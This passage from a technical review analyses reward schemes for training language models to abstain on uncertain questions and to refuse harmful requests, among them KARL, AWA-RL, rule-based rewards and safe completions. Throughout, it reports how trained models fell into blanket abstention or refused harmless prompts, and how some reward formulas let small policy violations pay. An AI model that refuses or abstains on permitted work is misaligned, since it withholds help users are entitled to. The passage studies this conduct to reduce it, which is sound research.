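The reward implies an answer threshold well below 0.5. Suppose seven of the eight responses attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. If the eighth also answers, it earns 2p − 1 on average. If it abstains, it earns +1 only when the other seven are all wrong, so its average is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Abstaining pays when

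$$(1-p)^7 > p$$

which holds for p below about 0.20. The threshold depends on the group size. It is about 0.32 for groups of four and 0.13 for groups of sixteen, because more attempts make it likelier that one succeeds.

Whether GRPO favours answering also depends on how often the model abstains. If the other seven responses are all abstentions, GRPO favours answering only above a 50% chance of being right, as it does under an error penalty when answers are rare. If all eight responses are abstentions, the group contains no correct response, so every abstention earns +1. A model that abstained on everything would receive the highest possible reward on every question, so KARL's reward cannot prevent blanket abstention by itself.

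### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues designed KARL after finding that models abstained more and more when trained with TruthRL's ternary reward. To find out why, they sampled groups of eight responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and sorted the groups by the kinds of responses they contained. Most of the groups that could change the abstention rate contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

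In such a group, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever it scores even slightly higher than a wrong answer. The model then abstains more, including on questions where it might soon have found the right answer. Once it abstains in every response, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. It resembles the collapse that Che and colleagues derived, but Gao and colleagues explain it by the mix of responses in each group.

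With the ternary reward and 64 questions per training step, Llama soon abstained on every question. Accuracy also fell early in training with 128 and 256 questions per step, but by less.

KARL's reward favours abstention just as strongly in these groups, so Gao and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A group with only wrong answers and abstentions then has no effect on training, but the reward still reinforces correct answers. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward.

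The table shows the results after training on 19,200 NQ questions, as percentages of correct, wrong and abstained responses.

| Version | Llama, NQ | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
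| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

With the ternary reward, Qwen abstained on 83.0% of the NQ questions and its accuracy roughly halved. KARL avoided this. After training with it, both models were slightly more accurate on NQ than before and made far fewer errors.

Whether KARL beats the ternary reward depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. On NQ, Qwen trained with KARL gave 14.4 percentage points more correct answers than the ternary version, but also 19.1 more wrong ones, so it scores lower if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Llama trained with KARL scores higher at that penalty, but lower once the penalty exceeds 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues instead use coverage times (1 − error rate) plus the abstention rate times accuracy. On this measure, KARL beats the ternary reward in seven of eight combinations of model and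 question set.

Most of KARL's advantage on NQ seems to come from training in two stages. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with KARL's reward throughout, it answered 36.0% of questions correctly and 14.0% incorrectly and abstained on 50.0%, almost the same as with the ternary reward. Using only the binary reward in the first stage also gave worse results, because the model stopped abstaining. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, so the final abstention rate was zero.

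As the thresholds predict, Llama abstained less when trained with larger groups, on 56.8% of the questions with groups of four and 40.6% with groups of eight, but groups of sixteen brought no further drop. The choice of training questions mattered more. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct response, so abstaining was almost never advantageous. The trained model abstained on 0.5% of the NQ test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

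### Other rewards based on the group

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, separate the effect of the group test from that of timing. They trained Qwen2.5 search agents to search Wikipedia several times before answering. An abstention earns 0.5 if none of the eight responses is correct and 0 otherwise. This implies a threshold of about 0.15 if we ignore the partial credit they give for nearly correct answers.

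They also switch the abstention reward off early in training, unless the model abstains in fewer than 5% of its responses. Once validation accuracy stops improving, they switch it on for questions where the model keeps giving similar answers, but leave it off where the answers vary widely. The table shows results for the 3B model as these parts are added one at a time.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstention rate |
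|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 on every question | 30.6% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 if no response in the group is correct | 37.8% | 35.2% |
| Same, but mostly off early in training | 43.3% | 20.4% |
| Same, and also off when answers vary widely | 44.8% | 16.8% |

The group test recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the fixed reward, and the timing recovered most of the rest. Liu and colleagues then checked the questions on which their models abstained. A model trained only for correctness answered roughly a quarter of them correctly within five attempts.

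*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of sixteen responses and weights correctness more heavily. Leaving aside the rewards for formatting and self-assessment, a correct answer earns 12 points and a wrong one 0. Abstaining earns 4 points if no response in the group is correct and loses 4 otherwise. By the same reasoning as for KARL, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 0.04.

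On GSM8K, adding this abstention reward to otherwise identical training cut Qwen2.5-7B's error rate from 15.2% to 9.2%, while its accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%. That is a very good tradeoff, but the model was also trained on GSM8K problems.

Huang and colleagues then drew 64 samples for each test question in four question sets. Between 78% and 83% of the abstentions were on questions that none of the samples answered correctly. But if the samples came from the trained model, the test is partly circular, because a question on which the model always abstains would count as one it cannot answer.

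A lucky guess can also pass a test that requires only one correct response. A model that is right 5% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in about a third of groups of eight responses, and KARL would penalize every abstention in those groups. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* gives a sense of how often this matters.

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) applies the same test to find questions that Qwen3-4B can answer without a search tool. Of the questions that passed, 18.1% early in training and 16.7% late in training had only one correct response out of eight.

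### Setting the reward from a success rate

A success rate carries more information than a pass or fail. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, give each question its own abstention reward, based on how often a model answered it correctly beforehand. Their method, AWA-RL, also trains search agents. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention starts from

$$R = 1 - \max(\hat p,\, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

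where p̂ is the earlier success rate. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it reduces the reward for abstaining. If the model used to get a question right 30% of the time, abstaining earns 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2.

If the earlier success rate p is still accurate, answering earns p on average, which is more than abstaining earns when p + p^γ > 1. The threshold for p is 0.5 at γ = 1 and about 0.25 at γ = 0.2. Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead compare p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put the threshold at about 0.03 for γ = 0.2. But the grader rewards actual correct answers, so the expected reward for answering is p rather than p^γ.

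A second formula adjusts the reward to the model's current behaviour. Let μ be the expected abstention rate, which is 1 minus the batch average of p̂^γ, and let m be the observed rate. The final reward for abstaining is

$$r = \begin{cases} R - \dfrac{m-\mu}{1-\mu}\,(1+R) & \text{if } m \ge \mu \\[2mm] R + \dfrac{\mu-m}{\mu}\,(1-R) & \text{if } m < \mu \end{cases}$$

Suppose R and μ are both 0.3. If the model abstains on 65% of the batch, the reward r falls to −0.35, and if it abstains on 15%, r rises to 0.65. At 100% abstention, r is −1 on every question, so the model can't gain by always abstaining, as it can under KARL's reward. But whenever the correction makes r negative, the model gets more reward for guessing than for abstaining, even on a question it has no chance of getting right.

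Zhang, Fan and colleagues compared AWA-RL with fixed abstention rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In runs that started from the ordinary model, a fixed reward of 0.05 led to abstention on 99.9% of the questions, although the threshold it implies is only 0.05. This fits the abstention trap, in which even a tiny reward for abstaining is enough to cause excessive abstention. AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 instead reached 45.9% accuracy with 24.6% abstention.

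In other runs, the model first imitated 5,000 search sessions by a stronger model (a "cold start"). The table gives the results of these runs, averaged over three question sets.

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold before batch correction | Correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.20 | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.40 | 46.9 / 19.3 / 33.8 |
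| Fixed at 0.6 | 0.60 | 43.8 / 14.1 / 42.1 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 0.19 | 54.5 / 33.0 / 12.5 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4 / 21.0 / 30.6 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 45.8 / 15.9 / 38.3 |

With a cold start, even fixed rewards did not cause a collapse, but AWA-RL still gave more correct answers at a similar error rate. At γ = 0.2, it gave 4.1 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with an error rate of 27.9% against 27.3%. The advantage was smaller for more cautious models. AWA-RL at γ = 1 gave 2 points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.6, but also 1.8 points more wrong ones.

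The success rates come from a model trained without an abstention reward, so a developer must first train that model and run it on every question. The rates then stay fixed. The batch correction can adjust the overall level of abstention as the model improves, but it cannot identify which questions the model has since learned to answer.

### Strengthening the signal without moving the threshold

TIAR, from Pan and colleagues, keeps TruthRL's ternary reward and changes the advantages instead. After GRPO has computed them, it adds

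$$w\,(1 - 2\hat p)$$

to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is now the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct and w is a weight, normally 1. In the earlier Crimean War example with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, p̂ is 1/3, so the abstention's advantage rises from +0.30 to +0.63.

This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones. The break-even point stays at 0.5, however, because both TruthRL's advantage for abstaining and the added term change sign when half of the attempted answers are correct. A model that is right 45% of the time still does better to abstain.

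Pan and colleagues add the term after normalization to protect correct answers. Using 1 − 2p̂ as the abstention reward itself would raise the group's mean on hard questions, which in the Crimean War example would lower the correct answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35. When they tried this version, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward, and the quality of abstentions barely changed.

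The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. Pan and colleagues measured abstention quality with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. On Llama, TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of 31 question sets, and its average accuracy was 72.6% against TruthRL's 72.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

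According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 score in five of six categories. In the results for one representative question set per category, TIAR leads outright in one category with Llama and two with Qwen3-8B, and ties for first in one more with each model.

### Questions the model sometimes gets right

The schemes differ most on questions that a model occasionally answers correctly. The table gives the better choice at three success rates, assuming that the model knows the question has an answer and, for the group tests, that the other responses attempt one.

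| Scheme | Basis for rewarding abstention | Answer threshold | Right 10% of the time | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | Label | Below 0 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| REIN | Any of 16 responses correct | 0.04 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| BAPO | Any of 8 responses correct | 0.15 | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| KARL | Any of 8 responses correct | 0.20 | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
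| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | Earlier success rate | 0.25 | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| TruthRL and TIAR | Share of group's answers correct | 0.5 | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |

At a 30% success rate, KARL and AWA-RL give the model an incentive to answer, even though 70% of its answers will be wrong. In an ordinary scoring rule where correct answers score 1 and abstentions score 0, KARL's threshold of 0.20 would correspond to an error penalty of 0.25, which few people would choose for medical questions.

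A low threshold makes more sense during training, because a model that answers a question correctly only occasionally can learn to do so reliably. The binary reward raised Llama's accuracy on NQ from 38.7% to 56.3%, a gain the model could not have made if it had abstained on those questions. This is a reason to reward attempts early and raise the threshold later. KARL's second stage removes the binary reward, but its threshold stays low as long as the model attempts most questions.

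The schemes also differ in the information they need. All of them need reference answers for grading. KARL, BAPO, REIN and TIAR otherwise use responses that GRPO already samples, although BAPO samples more for some questions that no response answers correctly. AWA-RL needs the additional model and its success rates. Labels can be reused across models, but someone has to write and check the unanswerable questions.

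The effect of unanswerable training questions also depends on the model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable and used an ordinary binary reward. The model without a cold start then abstained on 52.2% of the test questions. Its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 47.2% when it was trained without the unanswerable questions. The cold-started model abstained on only 1.8%, probably because it almost never produced an abstention for GRPO to reinforce.

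A group test can handle unanswerable questions without a label if the grader marks every attempted answer as wrong. No response in the group is then correct, so abstaining earns the reward. But the test cannot distinguish a question with missing information from one that is too hard for the model, and the user needs a different reply in each case. Abstain-R1 can reward the model for naming the missing condition because its training data include a reference explanation.

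## Rule-based rewards for when and how to refuse

Grading refusals requires applying the developer's policy, but not estimating what the model knows. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several responses to each prompt. Developers then train a network, called a reward model, to predict those rankings and use it to score the language model's responses during training. Any gap in the rankings therefore carries over to the reward model.

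### How human rankings can teach blanket refusal

After Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did their first training run on human safety data, the model got a perfect score for safety but refused every harmless prompt in their test set.

The annotators knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for months. Their instructions asked for diverse responses to each prompt but did not specify how many harmless prompts should include a low-ranked refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts included one, so the data had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model then gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers.

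A hypothetical example shows why that is enough to cause blanket refusal. Suppose a refusal earns 1 on a harmful request and 0.95 on a harmless one, while an answer earns 0 on a harmful request and 1 on a harmless one. Answering instead of refusing gains the model 0.05 if the request is harmless and loses it 1 if the request is harmful, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 95% sure that the request is harmless. If refusing a harmless request earned 0, that threshold would drop to 50%.

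Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. To stop the model from refusing everything, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about fifty. This worked, and the retrained model is the human-data baseline in their results.

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs.

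### Earlier attempts to write the rules down

One remedy is to replace a general preference with explicit rules. DeepMind did this for its chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, and asked each rater to try to make the chatbot break one of them. They trained a model on the raters' judgements to predict violations, then used its predictions alongside ordinary preferences in reinforcement learning. When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. The method still needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations, by Mu and colleagues' count.

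Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harm with the judgments of a language model, which compared pairs of responses to harmful prompts against a short list of written principles. Its choices trained the reward model. They wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of being evasive. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the grader to decide what is harmful, whereas a company deploying a model must enforce a much more detailed policy.

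OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using GPT-4 itself to sort each response into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, or a safe response that does not refuse. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, but a later one listed several places while discouraging smoking. OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the GPT-4 launch, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

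### From a policy to a number

Mu and colleagues (2024) turn a written policy into a reward in several steps. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category a response type, such as a hard refusal for malware requests, a soft refusal when a user expresses a wish to die, and compliance for permitted borderline requests. An automatic moderation model labels the training prompts.

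Next, the researchers break the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Four of them are that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, that it is judgmental, and that it complies at least partly. Rules for each response type combine the propositions into five classes:

- ideal
- acceptable, with flaws of style
- unacceptable, but free of disallowed content
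- illogical
- containing disallowed content

A language model grader reads the prompt, the response and one proposition, then answers yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, written φ. Five more features, one for each class, come from multiplying the relevant probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A hard refusal has 20 features in all.

The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness:

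$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \varphi_i$$

To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a harmful prompt these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. They then minimized the hinge loss, averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

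A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response outscores the worse one by at least 1 point. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. The method needs human labels for only 518 responses, and the researchers used those labels to refine the grader's instructions.

This small example uses invented scores and only four features. The harmful prompt asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. The harmless one asks for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, which the model trained on human safety data actually refused in one sample. On the harmful prompt, the weights are +0.5 for apologizing, +1.5 for refusing, −1 for judging and −2 for complying. On the harmless prompt, they are 0, −1, −0.5 and +1, in the same order.

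| Response | Reward model | Apologizes | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: tutorial | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Lock: scolding refusal | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| Lock: brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | 2.5 |
| Baseball: advice | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Baseball: brief, polite refusal | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

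The reward model alone ranks the lock tutorial first and scores refusing the baseball question above answering it. Adding the rules reverses both rankings and separates every pair in the table by more than 1 point, so the hinge loss is zero. Without the rules, the pair made up of the tutorial and the polite refusal would contribute 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the loss.

Because the rules act directly on the reward, the model loses points whenever it refuses a harmless prompt in training, even if such refusals were rare in the ranking data. The researchers can also check the total reward on held-out examples before they train anything.

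However, the scheme depends on accurate prompt labels. Of the 2,537 training prompts that the moderation model marked for a hard refusal, human annotators had assigned roughly 250 to another response type. If such a prompt is harmless, the reward trains the model to refuse it.

### Paying for the decision and for the style

The lock example combines an incentive to refuse with one that concerns only the wording of the refusal. Refusing at all, even with a scolding, raises the total from 0 to 1.4, and refusing briefly and politely adds another 1.1.

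The desired wording depends on the response type. The rules penalize a hard refusal for recommending professional help but require a soft refusal to recommend it. On harmless prompts, the rules mostly reward compliance, and the helpfulness model scores the quality of the answer.

Mu and colleagues measured style separately, as the share of responses that meet every requirement when the prompt calls for a hard refusal. The table below gives results for their medium-sized models on an internal automated test. In the paper's appendix, the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped for these runs, so this table follows the paper's discussion.

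| Training | Safe | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Human safety data plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Rules with hand-set weights from −1 to +1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Same weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

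The small hand-set weights changed the model's decisions but almost never produced the ideal style. Multiplying them by ten fixed much of the style but increased over-refusal. Perhaps the helpfulness model scored longer refusals higher, and a small bonus for brevity could not outweigh the difference.

The model trained on human safety data had the best refusal style but also over-refused the most, wrongly refusing a quarter of harmless requests. A developer who compared the models only on their refusals of harmful requests would therefore have picked it.

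Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3%, while safety fell by 3 points. The drop in over-refusal is 16 percentage points, or two-thirds of the unwarranted refusals, though Mu and colleagues call it a 16% reduction. With another cautious reward model, trained on outdated safety data, the rules cut over-refusal by about 10 points and also improved safety.

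### Results on the large models

For the main comparison, the researchers used PPO to train models about the size of GPT-4 on equal numbers of prompts that called for hard refusal and for compliance. Members of the team then judged responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each response. The table also includes results from two automated tests, one on XSTest and one on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

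| Test | Helpfulness only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation: safe | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Human evaluation: harmless requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| XSTest: harmless requests not refused | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| WildChat: safe | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that human safety data had caused, and scores on four general capability tests barely changed. But the human evaluation overstates the safety of all three models, because four-fifths of its prompts were harmless. On WildChat, a harder test, the rule-trained model produced unsafe content in 4.0% of responses, compared with 0.2% for the human-data model.

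Results on XSTest understate the benefit of the rules. XSTest supplied 198 of the 283 harmless prompts in the human evaluation, and the human-data model refused few of them. Most of that model's unwarranted refusals must therefore have come from the other 85, which real users wrote and the moderation model wrongly flagged.

Mu and colleagues summarize the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two rates. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, the model trained only for helpfulness 95.8, and the model trained on human safety data 91.7. The helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, therefore outscores the human-data model, which gave no unsafe responses. That ranking is hard to accept if an unsafe response does more harm than an unwarranted refusal.

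Compared with human safety data, the rules avoided 12.3 unwarranted refusals per 100 harmless prompts in the human evaluation but added 3.8 unsafe responses per 100 harmful prompts on WildChat. By a rough calculation, with equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, the rules are the better choice unless an unsafe response is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. If borderline but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones ten to one, the threshold rises to about 32. A developer could easily judge help with weapons to be worse than that, but would not judge a rude joke so harshly.

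### The mix of prompts

Mu and colleagues also found that raising the ratio of refusal prompts to compliance prompts improved safety but increased over-refusal. The reward for each response stayed the same, so the ratio would not have affected a model that could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of prompt. When a model cannot tell them apart, it tends toward the response that suits the more common kind. In Che and colleagues' example of blanket abstention, losses on hard questions similarly suppress answers to easy ones.

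Training the model on more of the safety prompts also improved safety and, most of all, refusal style, but it slightly increased over-refusal. Soft refusals were initially poor because the training set had only about a quarter as many prompts for them as for compliance. Equalizing the numbers improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other measures.

Some of the improvement came from training the model to imitate the ideal responses from the synthetic data before reinforcement learning. Without that stage, the share of harmless requests it fulfilled fell from 93.7% to 88.8%. With that stage but no rule-based reward, safety rose only from 84.9% to 89.2%.

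### Safe completions

Rule-based rewards still require deciding whether to refuse or comply with each prompt before scoring starts. A year later, OpenAI moved to a reward that scores the response instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two prompts that ask for the same currents, battery type and wire lengths to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse or comply, fully answered the prompt with technical wording but flatly refused the one that opened by bluntly asking how to light a pyrogen.

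They call their alternative safe completion. The policy's test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give usable instructions. The model should also refuse anyone who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Training has two stages. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe but less detailed answer, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one grader scores how safe the response is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

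$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving reasons for refusing and offering useful alternatives. A high score on either kind of help makes h high. The table uses invented scores for the pyrogen question.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
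| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General overview without figures | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A bare refusal earns almost nothing, even on a harmful prompt. This reverses the 2024 rules, under which a brief apology and refusal with nothing added was ideal. Because the reward cannot go below zero, a dangerous response that gives the full specifications scores only 0.05 points lower than a bare refusal. The incentive to be safe comes mainly from safe responses that score higher, so the model has to produce some of them during training. The imitation stage makes that likely.

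Another weakness, shown in the last row, is that a small violation increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. Going from the plain overview to the borderline version multiplies h by 1.29 and s by 0.8, so the reward rises. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly respecting the policy, but multiplying the two scores enforces the policy strictly only if the safety score drops steeply at the first violation.

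The formula itself also doesn't penalize over-refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Linux process and the model politely declines but suggests restarting the computer, the response is safe and offers an alternative. How much less reward it earns than a direct answer depends on how much lower the helpfulness grader scores it. If the two scores were close, the over-refusal from OpenAI's first run on human data could return, though with more polite refusals.

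### What safe completions changed

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, and differed only in safety method. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in many ways. A reasoning model marked every response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

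In the controlled pair, safe completion made the model safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left its safety about the same on other prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, adding safety education scores 2, and offering concrete alternatives scores 3. The model could gain a point without changing any decision to refuse. The harmless prompts are better evidence about unwarranted refusal, but the gain there was small, and the study doesn't report a separate over-refusal rate.

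Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grader. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgment of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Pair | Rated safe | More helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / safe completion, controlled | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

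Unsafe responses also became less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained with safe completion was about half a point more helpful.

On malicious prompts about illicit activity, however, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor. A reward that allows small violations in exchange for more help would produce this pattern, but the cause can't be confirmed because the experiment changed both the example responses and the reward.

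### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI has kept the approach. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety methods for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main measure on difficult prompts is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that the policy does not disallow. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so the company also measures helpfulness on legitimate requests. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats.

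Safe completion does not necessarily mean fewer refusals. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, such as self-harm, where refusing earns the points. GPT-5 scored 11.3, and the older GPT-4o scored 17.7. The lower score suggests that GPT-5 still declines most such requests, but it is not evidence of over-refusal because the prompts are not harmless.

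*ALTSTEER* (2026) separates when to refuse from how to refuse. It keeps the boundary between refusing and complying where it is and changes only what a refusal contains, adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same refusal can therefore be correct for one user and unwarranted for another, so a grader cannot determine whether it is warranted from the request and response alone.

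## Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Developers can label each training prompt as harmful or harmless instead of writing a detailed policy. Refusing then gains points on harmful prompts and loses points on harmless ones. The model never sees the labels, so whether refusing has the higher expected reward depends on how likely a request with that wording is to be harmful.

### What a penalty for refusing buys

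Suppose a correct refusal and correct compliance each earn +1. Complying with a harmful request costs L points, and refusing a harmless one costs k. If a request has probability h of being harmful, refusing earns h − (1 − h)k on average and complying earns (1 − h) − hL. Refusing therefore pays when

$$h > \frac{1+k}{2+k+L}$$

The numerator is the difference in reward between complying and refusing on a harmless prompt. The denominator is that difference plus 1 + L, the corresponding difference on a harmful prompt. The table gives the threshold for several penalties.

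| Cost of complying with a harmful request (L) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Suppose a model cannot tell 100 requests apart, and 40 of them are harmful. With L = 1 and k = 0, refusing them all earns 40 points and complying with them all earns 20. Raising k to 1 lowers the total for refusing to −20, so the model should now comply. That helps the 60 users with harmless requests, but the model also fulfils the 40 harmful ones. The penalty does not by itself help the model distinguish the two kinds of request.

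If the grader has only two scores for each label, GRPO cancels out the sizes of L and k, just as it can cancel out the size of an error penalty. Each harmful prompt then pushes the model towards refusing as strongly as each harmless prompt pushes it towards complying, so the effective threshold is 0.5 whatever values of L and k the developer chose.

The mix of training prompts still matters, as it did with rule-based rewards. If 20% of requests with a certain wording are harmful in a training set split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, about 69% of them will be harmful in a set where harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones nine to one.

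### A safety score and a helpfulness score

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason before it answers, using a method called TARS. The model first learns to imitate about 3,600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 1,000 harmful prompts. The researchers then train it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, varying the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%.

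On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation model rates the final answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate and violence. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. On harmless prompts, the reward is a general preference model's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

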